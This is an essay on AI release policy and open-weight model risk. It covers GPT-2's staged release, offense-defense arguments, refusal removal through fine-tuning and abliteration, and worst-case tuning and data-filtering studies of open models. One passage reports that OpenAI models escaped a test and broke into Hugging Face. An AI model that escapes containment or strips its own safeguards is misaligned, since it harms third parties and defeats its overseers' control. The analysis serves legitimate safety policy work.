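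Howard also saw an advantage in delaying the release, because other groups would probably need at least a couple of months to copy GPT-2, which would leave some time to prepare. Releasing a dangerous tool without warning would be like a zero-day, an attack on a software flaw that its maintainers have had no chance to fix. Still, Howard did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

Howard was right that others could copy it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to researchers. Two master's students at Brown University did publish one, partly to show how easy it was. The chipmaker Nvidia trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Other developers delayed releasing their models, including the University of Washington and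 the Allen Institute for AI, which had built Grover to generate and detect fake news.

But defenders could begin work without all the weights. In May, OpenAI released sample texts from all four sizes, including the two it was still withholding, which researchers could use to train detectors. Solaiman and colleagues later found that detectors trained on text from larger models also worked well on smaller ones. The samples therefore helped defenders while giving attackers much less than the model itself would have. This weakens Howard's case, although texts alone would not have let outsiders study how the model worked.

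**OpenAI was able to delay the full release of GPT-2 and learn from the delay, but this doesn't establish that the delay prevented any harm.** There was no comparable case in which OpenAI released everything in February. GPT-2 was also so unreliable that spammers would have struggled to get consistently convincing text from it without a lot of human checking, which alone could explain the lack of misuse.

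OpenAI would also have had trouble detecting the attackers Howard worried about most, state agencies, because they seldom plan their operations on public forums. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. It could reasonably conclude only that less skilled attackers were not yet an immediate threat.

Some people valued the episode mainly as practice. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute, praised the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted." Both had a point, since a trial run is most useful when little is at stake, but the company running it shouldn't exaggerate the danger.

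A staged release also works only if the material held back for later stages stays secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022, offering hosted access first, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

### When publication helps attackers more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) proposed judging such cases before their effects are known by asking whether publication would do more to help attackers cause harm or to help defenders prevent it. They left out the other benefits of science, so a publication that makes misuse somewhat worse could still be worthwhile overall.

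How much attackers gain from published research depends mainly on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Those who gain most are capable enough to understand a discovery but not to make it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability.

Which potential misusers benefit depends on what the developer publishes. An original scientific insight mostly helps skilled groups that nearly found it themselves. Code helps less skilled groups, and weights help people who could run a model but cannot afford to train one.

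The same two factors apply to defenders, along with some others. Publication may encourage more people to look for a solution, but that helps only if one exists. Someone then has to put the solution into use, which may be easy if a single company can do it centrally and hard if millions of people have to change their habits.

When someone finds a flaw in a widely used database program, disclosing it after a short delay favours the defenders on nearly every factor. Attackers may well find the flaw without help, because software has a steady supply of flaws and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. The maintainers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. If the finder tells the maintainers privately and waits before telling the public, attackers benefit little except against machines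 whose owners have not updated, and publication puts pressure on those owners to do so.

A powerful state might build its own model for writing persuasive fake text, but many smaller groups could not, so publishing the weights of such a model would help them a lot. Large social media companies, which are among the most important defenders, employ their own AI researchers and would probably have learned of the technique anyway. As with scams, there is no flaw to patch. People could learn to distrust what they read, but they would then also distrust things that are true.

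Detectors help, but a propagandist can also use a published detector to decide which drafts to discard. The Grover team found that when it threw out the texts its detector recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

Shevlane and Dafoe give a similar example in which criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, and nobody would want to give up that habit.

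According to Solaiman and colleagues, platforms already rely heavily on information other than the text, such as how many accounts share an internet address, how quickly they post and which other accounts they are connected to. A platform can act on these signals centrally, whether a person or a model wrote the message, so fake text is easier to defend against on a large, well-run platform than in private email. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than it does in computer security.

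Shevlane and Dafoe also reject researchers' common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, so their own decision makes no difference. OpenAI used a related argument in May 2019, when it said that many groups could already train something like the 355-million-parameter version. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask instead what decision they would like the whole field to make. If every lab assumes the others will publish, all of them will publish and none will feel responsible.

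This rule is hard for a company to follow alone, since it may lose customers by holding back and still fail to keep the technology from attackers. That is a good reason for developers to coordinate, as several did for a few months in 2019. But OpenAI found coordination hard even among well-intentioned researchers. It was largely unable to learn how far other groups had got in copying GPT-2, because they too kept unfinished research private.

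### How far the lesson of computer security applies

Security experts have long warned against "security through obscurity," which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. If a company keeps a bad lock design secret, burglars will probably learn its weakness before customers do. The legal scholar Peter Swire, whose work Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, explained that openness suits software because flaws are hard to keep secret for long, and more programmers can fix them when more know about them. An army, by contrast, keeps the positions of its landmines secret because it has little to learn from outsiders about them, and an enemy who knew them could walk around the mines.

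This lesson applies quite well to the safeguards around a hosted model. A filter that works only because nobody knows which words it looks for will stop working once attackers discover them by trial and error. An outside researcher who discovers a jailbreak and reports it privately helps the developer fix it.

The warning against obscurity concerns hidden defences, so it applies poorly to model weights, which are a tool attackers could use. If the tool is dangerous, withholding it leaves attackers worse off, even if they understand how it works. Withholding fails only when they can make, steal or borrow another one. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that obscurity was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2 because motivated groups could copy it from the published description. If copying it cost $100,000, as Howard estimated, they were right. By 2024, OpenAI put the cost of creating a highly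 capable model at hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so withholding such a model could keep it from most attackers for longer.

Software flaws themselves no longer fit the comparison as well as they did in 2019. A researcher who discloses a flaw gives the maintainers one thing to fix, but if a developer releases a model that can find flaws, attackers can use it on thousands of programs, many with no active maintainer. A month's warning may be enough to fix one flaw, but is unlikely to be enough to fix all the flaws such a model could find.

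Developers can still give defenders a head start. In a comment to the NTIA, a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) suggested that a company with a seriously dangerous model might alert operators of critical infrastructure or limit access before a wide release. It compared this to security researchers withholding details of a flaw until defenders can patch it. Anthropic's decision to limit Claude Mythos Preview to vetted users follows similar reasoning. The head start is temporary, since OpenAI expected the most advanced capabilities to spread widely eventually.

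Disclosure habits from computer security can mislead people in other fields. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a method for deriving a building's master key from an ordinary key. Publishing such a method was normal in computer security, but locksmiths called it irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems with ordinary locks. A model that helps with biological weapons is more like the master key than a software bug, because there may be no vaccine for a new virus, and knowing how someone would make the virus does not necessarily help anyone develop one.

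### Openness between rival developers

Publishing algorithms also puts more developers close to the front, Bostrom argues, because the remaining differences between them come mainly from computing power and data. The leader then can't pause without losing its lead. If making an advanced system safe takes six months after the rest of it is finished, a developer with a two-year lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead will fall behind a competitor that skips it. A developer with a small lead can also fall behind by adopting a safety measure that makes its system slower or less capable.

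Bostrom's main concern was whether developers could control a very advanced system, but his argument also applies to safeguards against misuse. Testing takes time, and filters turn away some paying customers. A company that is barely ahead will find the delay and the lost customers harder to accept.

Bostrom also considers a future in which someone could cheaply engineer a destructive microorganism while protection remained very expensive. The more independent groups had the technology, the more likely one of them would be to release the organism, through malice, blackmail or accident. Musk's argument for giving AI to as many people as possible therefore holds if the well-meaning majority can stop the rest, but not if a single attacker can do more damage than everyone else can prevent.

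The case for secrecy is not clear-cut either. Bostrom thought faster AI progress would have mostly good effects in the short and medium term, and that openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good in the long term too. Secrecy also doesn't guarantee a comfortable lead. OpenAI stopped publishing its methods in 2023 and still faced a close competitor in DeepSeek by January 2025, though the race might have been even closer if OpenAI had published everything.

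### What secrecy costs

Secrecy can hide careless safety work. Outsiders who don't know how a company trained or tested a model can't tell whether it removed dangerous material from the data or ignored a worrying test result. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI committed to independent auditing and said it planned to give more technical details to third parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. This is a sensible compromise because auditors can inspect those details without revealing them to attackers, but the report named no auditor for this task and set no date.

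Auditors also need to be independent of the company that gives them access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that researchers with early access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results, and proposes that a neutral board choose who gets access. OpenAI's standard agreement with its GPT-2 partners, for example, required them to submit a manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher and to get written approval. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds, but the summary of the agreement mentions no outsider who would decide whether a safety objection was genuine. The partners also accepted unlimited liability, while OpenAI's was significantly limited.

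Secrecy also concentrates power. In an April 2023 talk, published as Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), Sutskever acknowledged that open-source AI prevents the builders from gathering too much power, but held that releasing very capable future models would be irresponsible. OpenAI has argued since GPT-3 that hosted access spreads the benefits more widely, because a small business can use a model it could never afford to run. Hosted access does spread the benefits, but OpenAI keeps control because it sets the price and the rules and can cut off any customer.

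Publishing everything would not make power equal, though. Bostrom points out that once everyone has the algorithms, access to computing power matters more, which favours people and governments who are already rich. A small firm with a published frontier model may still have to rent the machines to run it from a company like Microsoft.

The hardest objection for developers to answer is that restricting access to models hinders outside research. OpenAI told the NTIA that openly released weights had helped academics study the inner workings of AI models. An API normally shows them only what goes in and what comes out. OpenAI did offer academics access to GPT-3, but by September 2020 it had tens of thousands of applicants and had started with very few of them. It was giving priority to work on fairness and representation, so someone studying fraud might have waited a long time.

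Solaiman and colleagues had already suggested a better system, in which an institution would vet researchers once and then let them use several companies' models under the same terms, much as some genetics projects share data. But they acknowledged that each additional partner makes a leak or hack more likely.

The developers' best reply is that keeping their models' weights private has let them stop misuse they otherwise could not have stopped. With Microsoft's help, OpenAI found state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and disrupted their operations.

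This is a strong reason to keep the weights of a dangerous model private, but it does not justify keeping safety methods or test results secret. OpenAI seems to accept this for at least some of its research. In *Hello World*, the first post on OpenAI's alignment blog, its researchers promised to share early and unfinished work that they would not otherwise have published. Outsiders can build on such work, but they can't check whether it holds for OpenAI's strongest models unless OpenAI gives them access.

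## What changes when a model's weights are public?

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, and even a limited release can become public. In March 2023, Meta tried to limit who could use its first LLaMA model, but people soon shared the weights over peer-to-peer networks, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues recalled in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024).

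Who can monitor a copy of the model depends on where it runs. On a private computer, only the user sees the requests. A cloud company that rents out plain machines may not know which model a customer has installed on them. Companies that offer open models ready to use do know, and they could filter requests or ban accounts, perhaps with the developer's help. A criminal can avoid such a service by running the model somewhere else.

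Removing a model's refusals is much easier than training a model. Developers usually add refusals late in training, and the knowledge the model already had remains when the refusals are removed. One way to remove them is to fine-tune the model on examples in which it complies. Another, called abliteration, is to find the internal activity that accompanies refusals and edit the weights to suppress it. People have published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so a misuser may only need to download one.

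If a provider allows customers to fine-tune a hosted model, they can weaken its refusals too. But the provider can inspect the training examples and close the customer's account.

### What users gain

The same lack of control also helps well-intentioned users. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to an AI company. It can also keep using a version that works, whereas the provider of a hosted model may change or retire it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists both benefits.

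Open models are often cheaper as well, for attackers as much as for other users. AISI compared prices on cybersecurity tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, cost $0.28.

Open weights let researchers study a model's inner workings, and they keep the model available so that others can repeat experiments. Safeguards can also hinder legitimate research. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project that simulated human behaviour online, including abusive speech, which most hosted models would have suppressed. But researchers also need the training data to answer some questions, such as whether a model's bias came from that data, and most developers keep it private.

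Open weights also reduce the power of a few companies to decide how models may be used. If OpenAI's rules block a lawful use, the customer can only complain or leave, while the user of an open model can modify the model. But users still depend on developers for new models, because training one remains expensive. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing cost of Meta's Llama 2 series at around $6 million at 2024 rental prices, and users who could not pay that had to rely on Meta to publish the next version.

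### Measuring the added risk step by step

Kapoor and colleagues argued that people disagreed about open models partly because they were answering different questions. Some asked whether a model could help with a harmful task, while others asked whether it would help more than a web search. The paper therefore proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk and applied them to the use of AI to find software flaws.

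| Step | Question | Answer for finding software flaws, early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what? | Lone hackers, small groups or states would automate the search for flaws |
| Existing risk | How bad is the threat without open models? | Attackers need only one usable flaw, and many already use automated search tools |
| Existing defences | What protects people now? | Layers of security, owners scanning their own code, rewards for reporting flaws |
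| Marginal risk | What do open models add? | No known case of attackers succeeding with one, and misuse of hosted models is also hard to recognise |
| New defences | How easily can defenders respond? | They can use the same models and can watch their own systems for attacks |
| Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, invest in them, and the balance does not shift much as models improve |

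They concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. For fake sexual images of real people, the same method led to the opposite conclusion. Open image models made these images much easier to produce, some of the models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, and there was no good way to withdraw them. For phishing emails, Kapoor and colleagues noted that existing filters can catch a malicious message whether a person or a model wrote it. Filters do not catch everything, but they make the added risk smaller than a convincing sample email might suggest.

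The conclusion about software flaws is now out of date. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 test on the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish some security fixes before the updated browser reaches users, and a skilled reader can work out the flaw from the fix. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each.

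This test shows that an open model can now do valuable work for an attacker, which Kapoor and colleagues didn't think anyone had demonstrated in 2024. Researchers ran the test, so it doesn't show that criminals have done the same. It also gives reason to doubt the assumption about defenders, because Firefox's developers may have better tools than the attacker, but their users are exposed until the update arrives. The obvious response is to shorten that delay, which is easier for Firefox's developers than for, say, the owners of old industrial equipment.

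The method has held up better than the 2024 answer because it shows which assumption to recheck. It also makes weak arguments easier to spot. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left at least one step incomplete. The 25 authors included employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub (which Microsoft owns), companies with an interest in open models, but the same steps can lead to an argument against release, as the example of sexual images shows.

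Kapoor and colleagues said their method can't settle whether to release a model. It does not weigh risks against benefits, and it misses dangers nobody has thought of. The estimate of added risk also depends on the comparison, since a new open model may add little risk compared with last month's open model but a lot compared with a hosted model that has good safeguards.

### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

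Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, some of its researchers tried to find out what a capable attacker could modify it to do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that developers usually tested how often the released version of an open model refused harmful requests, even though a determined attacker would modify the model.

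They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then acted as that attacker, training the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward.

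They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities did not decline. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material. It was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into real protocols for it to practise on. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a program or decodes a message to find hidden text.

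Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o3 and three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They chose o3 because OpenAI had already judged it below its "High" level of danger in both fields. In biology, High means a model could give beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what a clever jailbreaker might get from a hosted model.

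**The altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on nearly everything.** In OpenAI's own biology tests, it scored below o3 on everything except questions about practical know-how, where it led by one point. In outside tests by SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and about three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. Both the altered and original versions of gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models on a new test about why experiments go wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available.

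The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, possibly by chance. Both it and o3 failed every time they had to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, unless the researchers gave them hints. Most of the trained model's failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up on promising ideas, not from a lack of hacking knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional ones. An attacker searching public code at home might accept that, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

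These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Wallace and colleagues did not give the same malicious training to the other open models they compared with gpt-oss. If that training would also have improved Kimi K2, gpt-oss added even less harmful capability than the scores suggest.

The researchers may also have underestimated the worst case. They used simple tools and fairly small sets of training data, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and they did not put back the dangerous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. People can also apply better training methods to the same weights later, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the weights if its estimate is wrong. But a serious attacker in late 2026 would more likely start from a newer and stronger open model.

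Wallace and colleagues warned that the small increases in capability from successive releases could add up to a dangerous level. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High threshold, and that developers would then need new protections to keep releasing weights safely.

### Can protection survive retraining?

One possible safeguard is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The researchers came from AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a group that publishes open models.

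Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of technical terms, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training data. The strictest version removed all of them. A gentler version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the final phase of training and keep the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

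O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions on related but harmless biology, such as which mutations appeared when a flu virus spread through the air between mammals, rather than asking how to make weapons. They removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, which mattered because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-choice test. When the filtered models had to judge each answer separately, they did no better than chance. Their knowledge of other subjects appeared unharmed.

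The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The models still resisted learning it, whereas earlier defences, which developers added after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, quickly stopped working even when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. A business with no harmful intent could therefore remove the protection without noticing when it adapts such a model to its own documents.

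This is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would probably cost around $100 to rent. The attacker in OpenAI's study had at least 10,000 times as much to spend. A bigger model would cost more to retrain, but we can't tell from the experiment whether filtering would hold against a budget that large.

Filtering also fails if the attacker can supply the missing knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a scientific abstract containing the answer, it answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and gave it the text. They point out that someone who can find the right text may not need the model much. This is reassuring when the answer is in a single abstract, but a strong model could still help by combining scattered papers and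 explaining them to a beginner.

OpenAI's experience suggests that removing only some of the biology text from a model's training data does not make the model much worse at biology. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Presumably gpt-oss learned most of the same things from the text that remained.

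Filtering seems less likely to help with cyberattacks. A developer can leave out most of virology and still have a good office assistant, but the skills needed to attack software overlap heavily with those needed to write and repair it. Wallace and colleagues' finding that gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because of poor planning and tool use supports this view. Developers are working hard to fix those weaknesses because customers want agents that can finish long tasks. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on deliberately false biology, which didn't improve on filtering and often increased the models' scores.

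### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models cannot yet keep robust safeguards, a lot depends on how long a dangerous ability is available through a company's API before anyone can download a model that has it. Several groups have estimated this delay by finding the older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one.

AISI's July 2026 analysis estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months on cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined one model in detail in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry looked at Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 tests, separating those with public questions from those with private ones.

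| Estimate | Date | Ability | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| CAISI, for GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, for GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry, for GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | Mixed, public tests | 4–6 months |
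| *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | Mixed, private tests | 8–10 months |

Training probably contributes to the difference between results on public and private tests. Developers can prepare a model for questions already online, even by accident. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6. This result is a reason to trust the longer estimates somewhat more, at least for general ability.

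In July 2026, AISI wasn't sure that open models would soon match the big advances in cyberattack capability that closed models had made that spring. A joint British and American test that month found that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was "significantly below" the best closed models. According to TechInformed, it never succeeded in using flaws in the software that executes programs inside Google's Chrome browser to run code of its choice. The strongest comparison models did so for 20 of 41 flaws on average.

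By December the situation had changed. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports tests of Moonshot's next model, whose weights were released in November. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi completed the whole attack on a simulated small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version, where Mythos 5 came close but failed. With so few attempts, these results show that the models are similar, not that Kimi is better. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42.

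Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June and restricted who could use it and for what. Its level of hacking ability was therefore available to anyone, without those restrictions, about five months later. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had. The networks also had no human defenders who might have noticed the intrusion. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed ones in 2027.

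These delays are estimates of how long defenders have to prepare, and only defenders with access to the closed models get the full benefit. Five months is long enough to find and fix flaws in software that updates itself, but it is short for a hospital that needs to budget for new equipment.

Running a top open model also takes powerful machines at first, which gives some further protection against people without money or skill. But this protection does not last long. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card were at most a year behind the best models.

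### What safeguards do Chinese open models have?

The strongest open models in these tests all came from Chinese companies, and they have some safeguards. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, such as sabotage. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used published jailbreaks. When a jailbreak changed its answers, they often became less detailed.

But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known flaws, without stating a malicious purpose, GLM-5.2 never refused. A security tester might make the same requests, which is the dual-use problem again, but a company hosting the model could at least ask who was making them. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese ones.

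Two other Chinese models also did little to resist hacking tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and the testers didn't need to alter it or use a jailbreak.

Better refusals would still help, because some people misuse whatever model is easiest to use and won't look for an altered copy. They would do little to stop a serious attacker. CAISI treats its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, since anyone running the model on their own machines can remove the refusals. Chinese and American developers therefore differ more in whether they publish the weights of their best models than in how well they train those models to refuse.

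Publishing weights can make business sense for a smaller company. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and API access even after other companies host its model.

### Where the companies stand

The argument over open weights intensified in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Those models were closed, but people worried about what would happen when open ones became as capable. Within days, many AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had signed. OpenAI and Google added their names later, and Anthropic did not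 sign.

The letter's signatories have made very different choices about which models to publish. OpenAI published gpt-oss but keeps its strongest models on its own and its partners' servers. Meta was for years the best-known American publisher of open weights, through its Llama models. The signatories agree that the government should not ban the publication of weights altogether, a position that leaves each company free to decide which models to publish.

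Microsoft sells OpenAI's closed models and also hosts other developers' models, so it can profit whichever its customers choose. When a customer uses an open model through a service Microsoft runs, Microsoft can check for abuse and close the account, which the model's original developer cannot do. Stricter checks might send some customers to a less careful host, so these checks would work better if several large cloud companies adopted similar rules.

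Nvidia, which makes most of its money from the chips that run AI, also led dozens of companies in forming an alliance to build open tools for cyber defence. In a recent example supporting that idea, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more.

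Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thought Delangue was overstating this. Unlike a hospital, a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week. Papadatos concluded that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities." This demand is narrower than a ban on open weights, and most existing open models would presumably meet it.

Some defenders of open models have also begun to reconsider. In October, after researchers disclosed a wave of serious software flaws, Lambert (2026) published a post titled *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Lambert did not blame open models for the flaws, and saw the heavy workload of emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working, but expected the rise in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

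I think the critics have the better argument for models that can carry out attacks on their own, because a mistake can't be undone and the known protections can be removed. For weaker models, the benefits are real and the added risk is often small.

An American ban on publishing weights would not stop Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai from publishing theirs. It could still delay the spread of the most dangerous abilities if American models remain ahead. That would give defenders a few more months, but people who want an open model would have mostly Chinese ones to choose from.

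OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2025 that releasing open models safely would probably require new protections once they reached High capability. The protections tested since then cover biology better than hacking, and none withstands every attack. OpenAI has opposed a ban, but it has not yet explained what it would do with an open model that reached that level.

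## How do developers decide whether a model is safe enough to release?

OpenAI judged gpt-oss against the High level in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets rules for models that could help cause a catastrophe. The company published the first version in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. Microsoft has a similar document, which grew out of safety commitments it made with fifteen other AI developers in May 2024.

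OpenAI and Microsoft follow roughly the same steps. They choose the harms they fear most and describe how capable a model would have to be to contribute to each. They test new models for those abilities, add safeguards to the models that have them, and judge whether the remaining risk is small enough. The tests are elaborate, but neither company has published a formula for making that judgement. An executive then decides whether to release the model.

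### Which harms count?

OpenAI's framework covers only "severe harm," meaning an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This leaves out most of the misuse that OpenAI's investigators report. A fraud that cost its victims a billion dollars would fall far below that threshold, and OpenAI would handle it through its usage policies and account bans. The company says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get enough attention.

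The law sets a lower threshold for harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, covers single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in losses.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible way for it to cause severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, impossible to achieve in the same way with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three capabilities currently qualify, each with two thresholds:

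| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps someone with basic technical training create a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
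| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI rates a capability High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse and Critical if it could create a new kind of danger. It requires safeguards before releasing a model with a High capability. A model with a Critical capability also needs them during development, because someone could steal it or it could do damage on its own before release.

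In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the capabilities it tracks, arguing that many of persuasion's risks needed society-wide solutions. It also stopped setting thresholds for nuclear weapons, because the necessary knowledge is classified and the materials are hard to get.

### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance what score on each would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. It aims to test a version that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, because a determined attacker may get past the refusals. It treats the results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use a model. If the scores leave doubt, OpenAI can order a "deep dive," such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to get dangerous help from the model.

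The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI. If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it also considers a report on the safeguards. The report lists the ways someone could cause severe harm with the model, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the risk that remains. OpenAI can argue that malicious users won't be able to get harmful help from the model, that it will catch them in time, or that it gives access only to people it trusts.

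The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards inadequate, but it has no veto. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides, and may do so without the group. The company's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board of directors can reverse a decision, and its safety committee can demand information.

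OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company used test scores to rate the model in biology. OpenAI compared Astra's scores on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge with those of experts. Astra scored 56% on virology problems, above the threshold of 31%, and 41% on correcting mistakes in published protocols, below the threshold of 54%.

On a third test, Astra scored 63%, below the threshold of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. This was a cautious way to count, because a model that refuses a question might answer it correctly if jailbroken. OpenAI therefore considered Astra above the threshold on three of the four tests and rated it High.

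### How Microsoft's procedure differs

The February 2026 version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* tracks five capabilities. Three have thresholds: helping people build weapons of mass destruction, helping them carry out destructive cyberattacks, and completing expert-level work autonomously. Microsoft added the other two this year, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, and is still researching how to test for them.

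Microsoft first tests a model for general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and advanced software engineering. It calls these "leading indicators" because it expects them to appear before the abilities that pose these dangers. It runs the tests several times during training, again before release, and at least every six months. Only a model that shows frontier ability gets a deeper assessment, in which testers try to bring out its full abilities, for example by connecting it to tools or training it further. They then rate it low, medium, high or critical for each danger.

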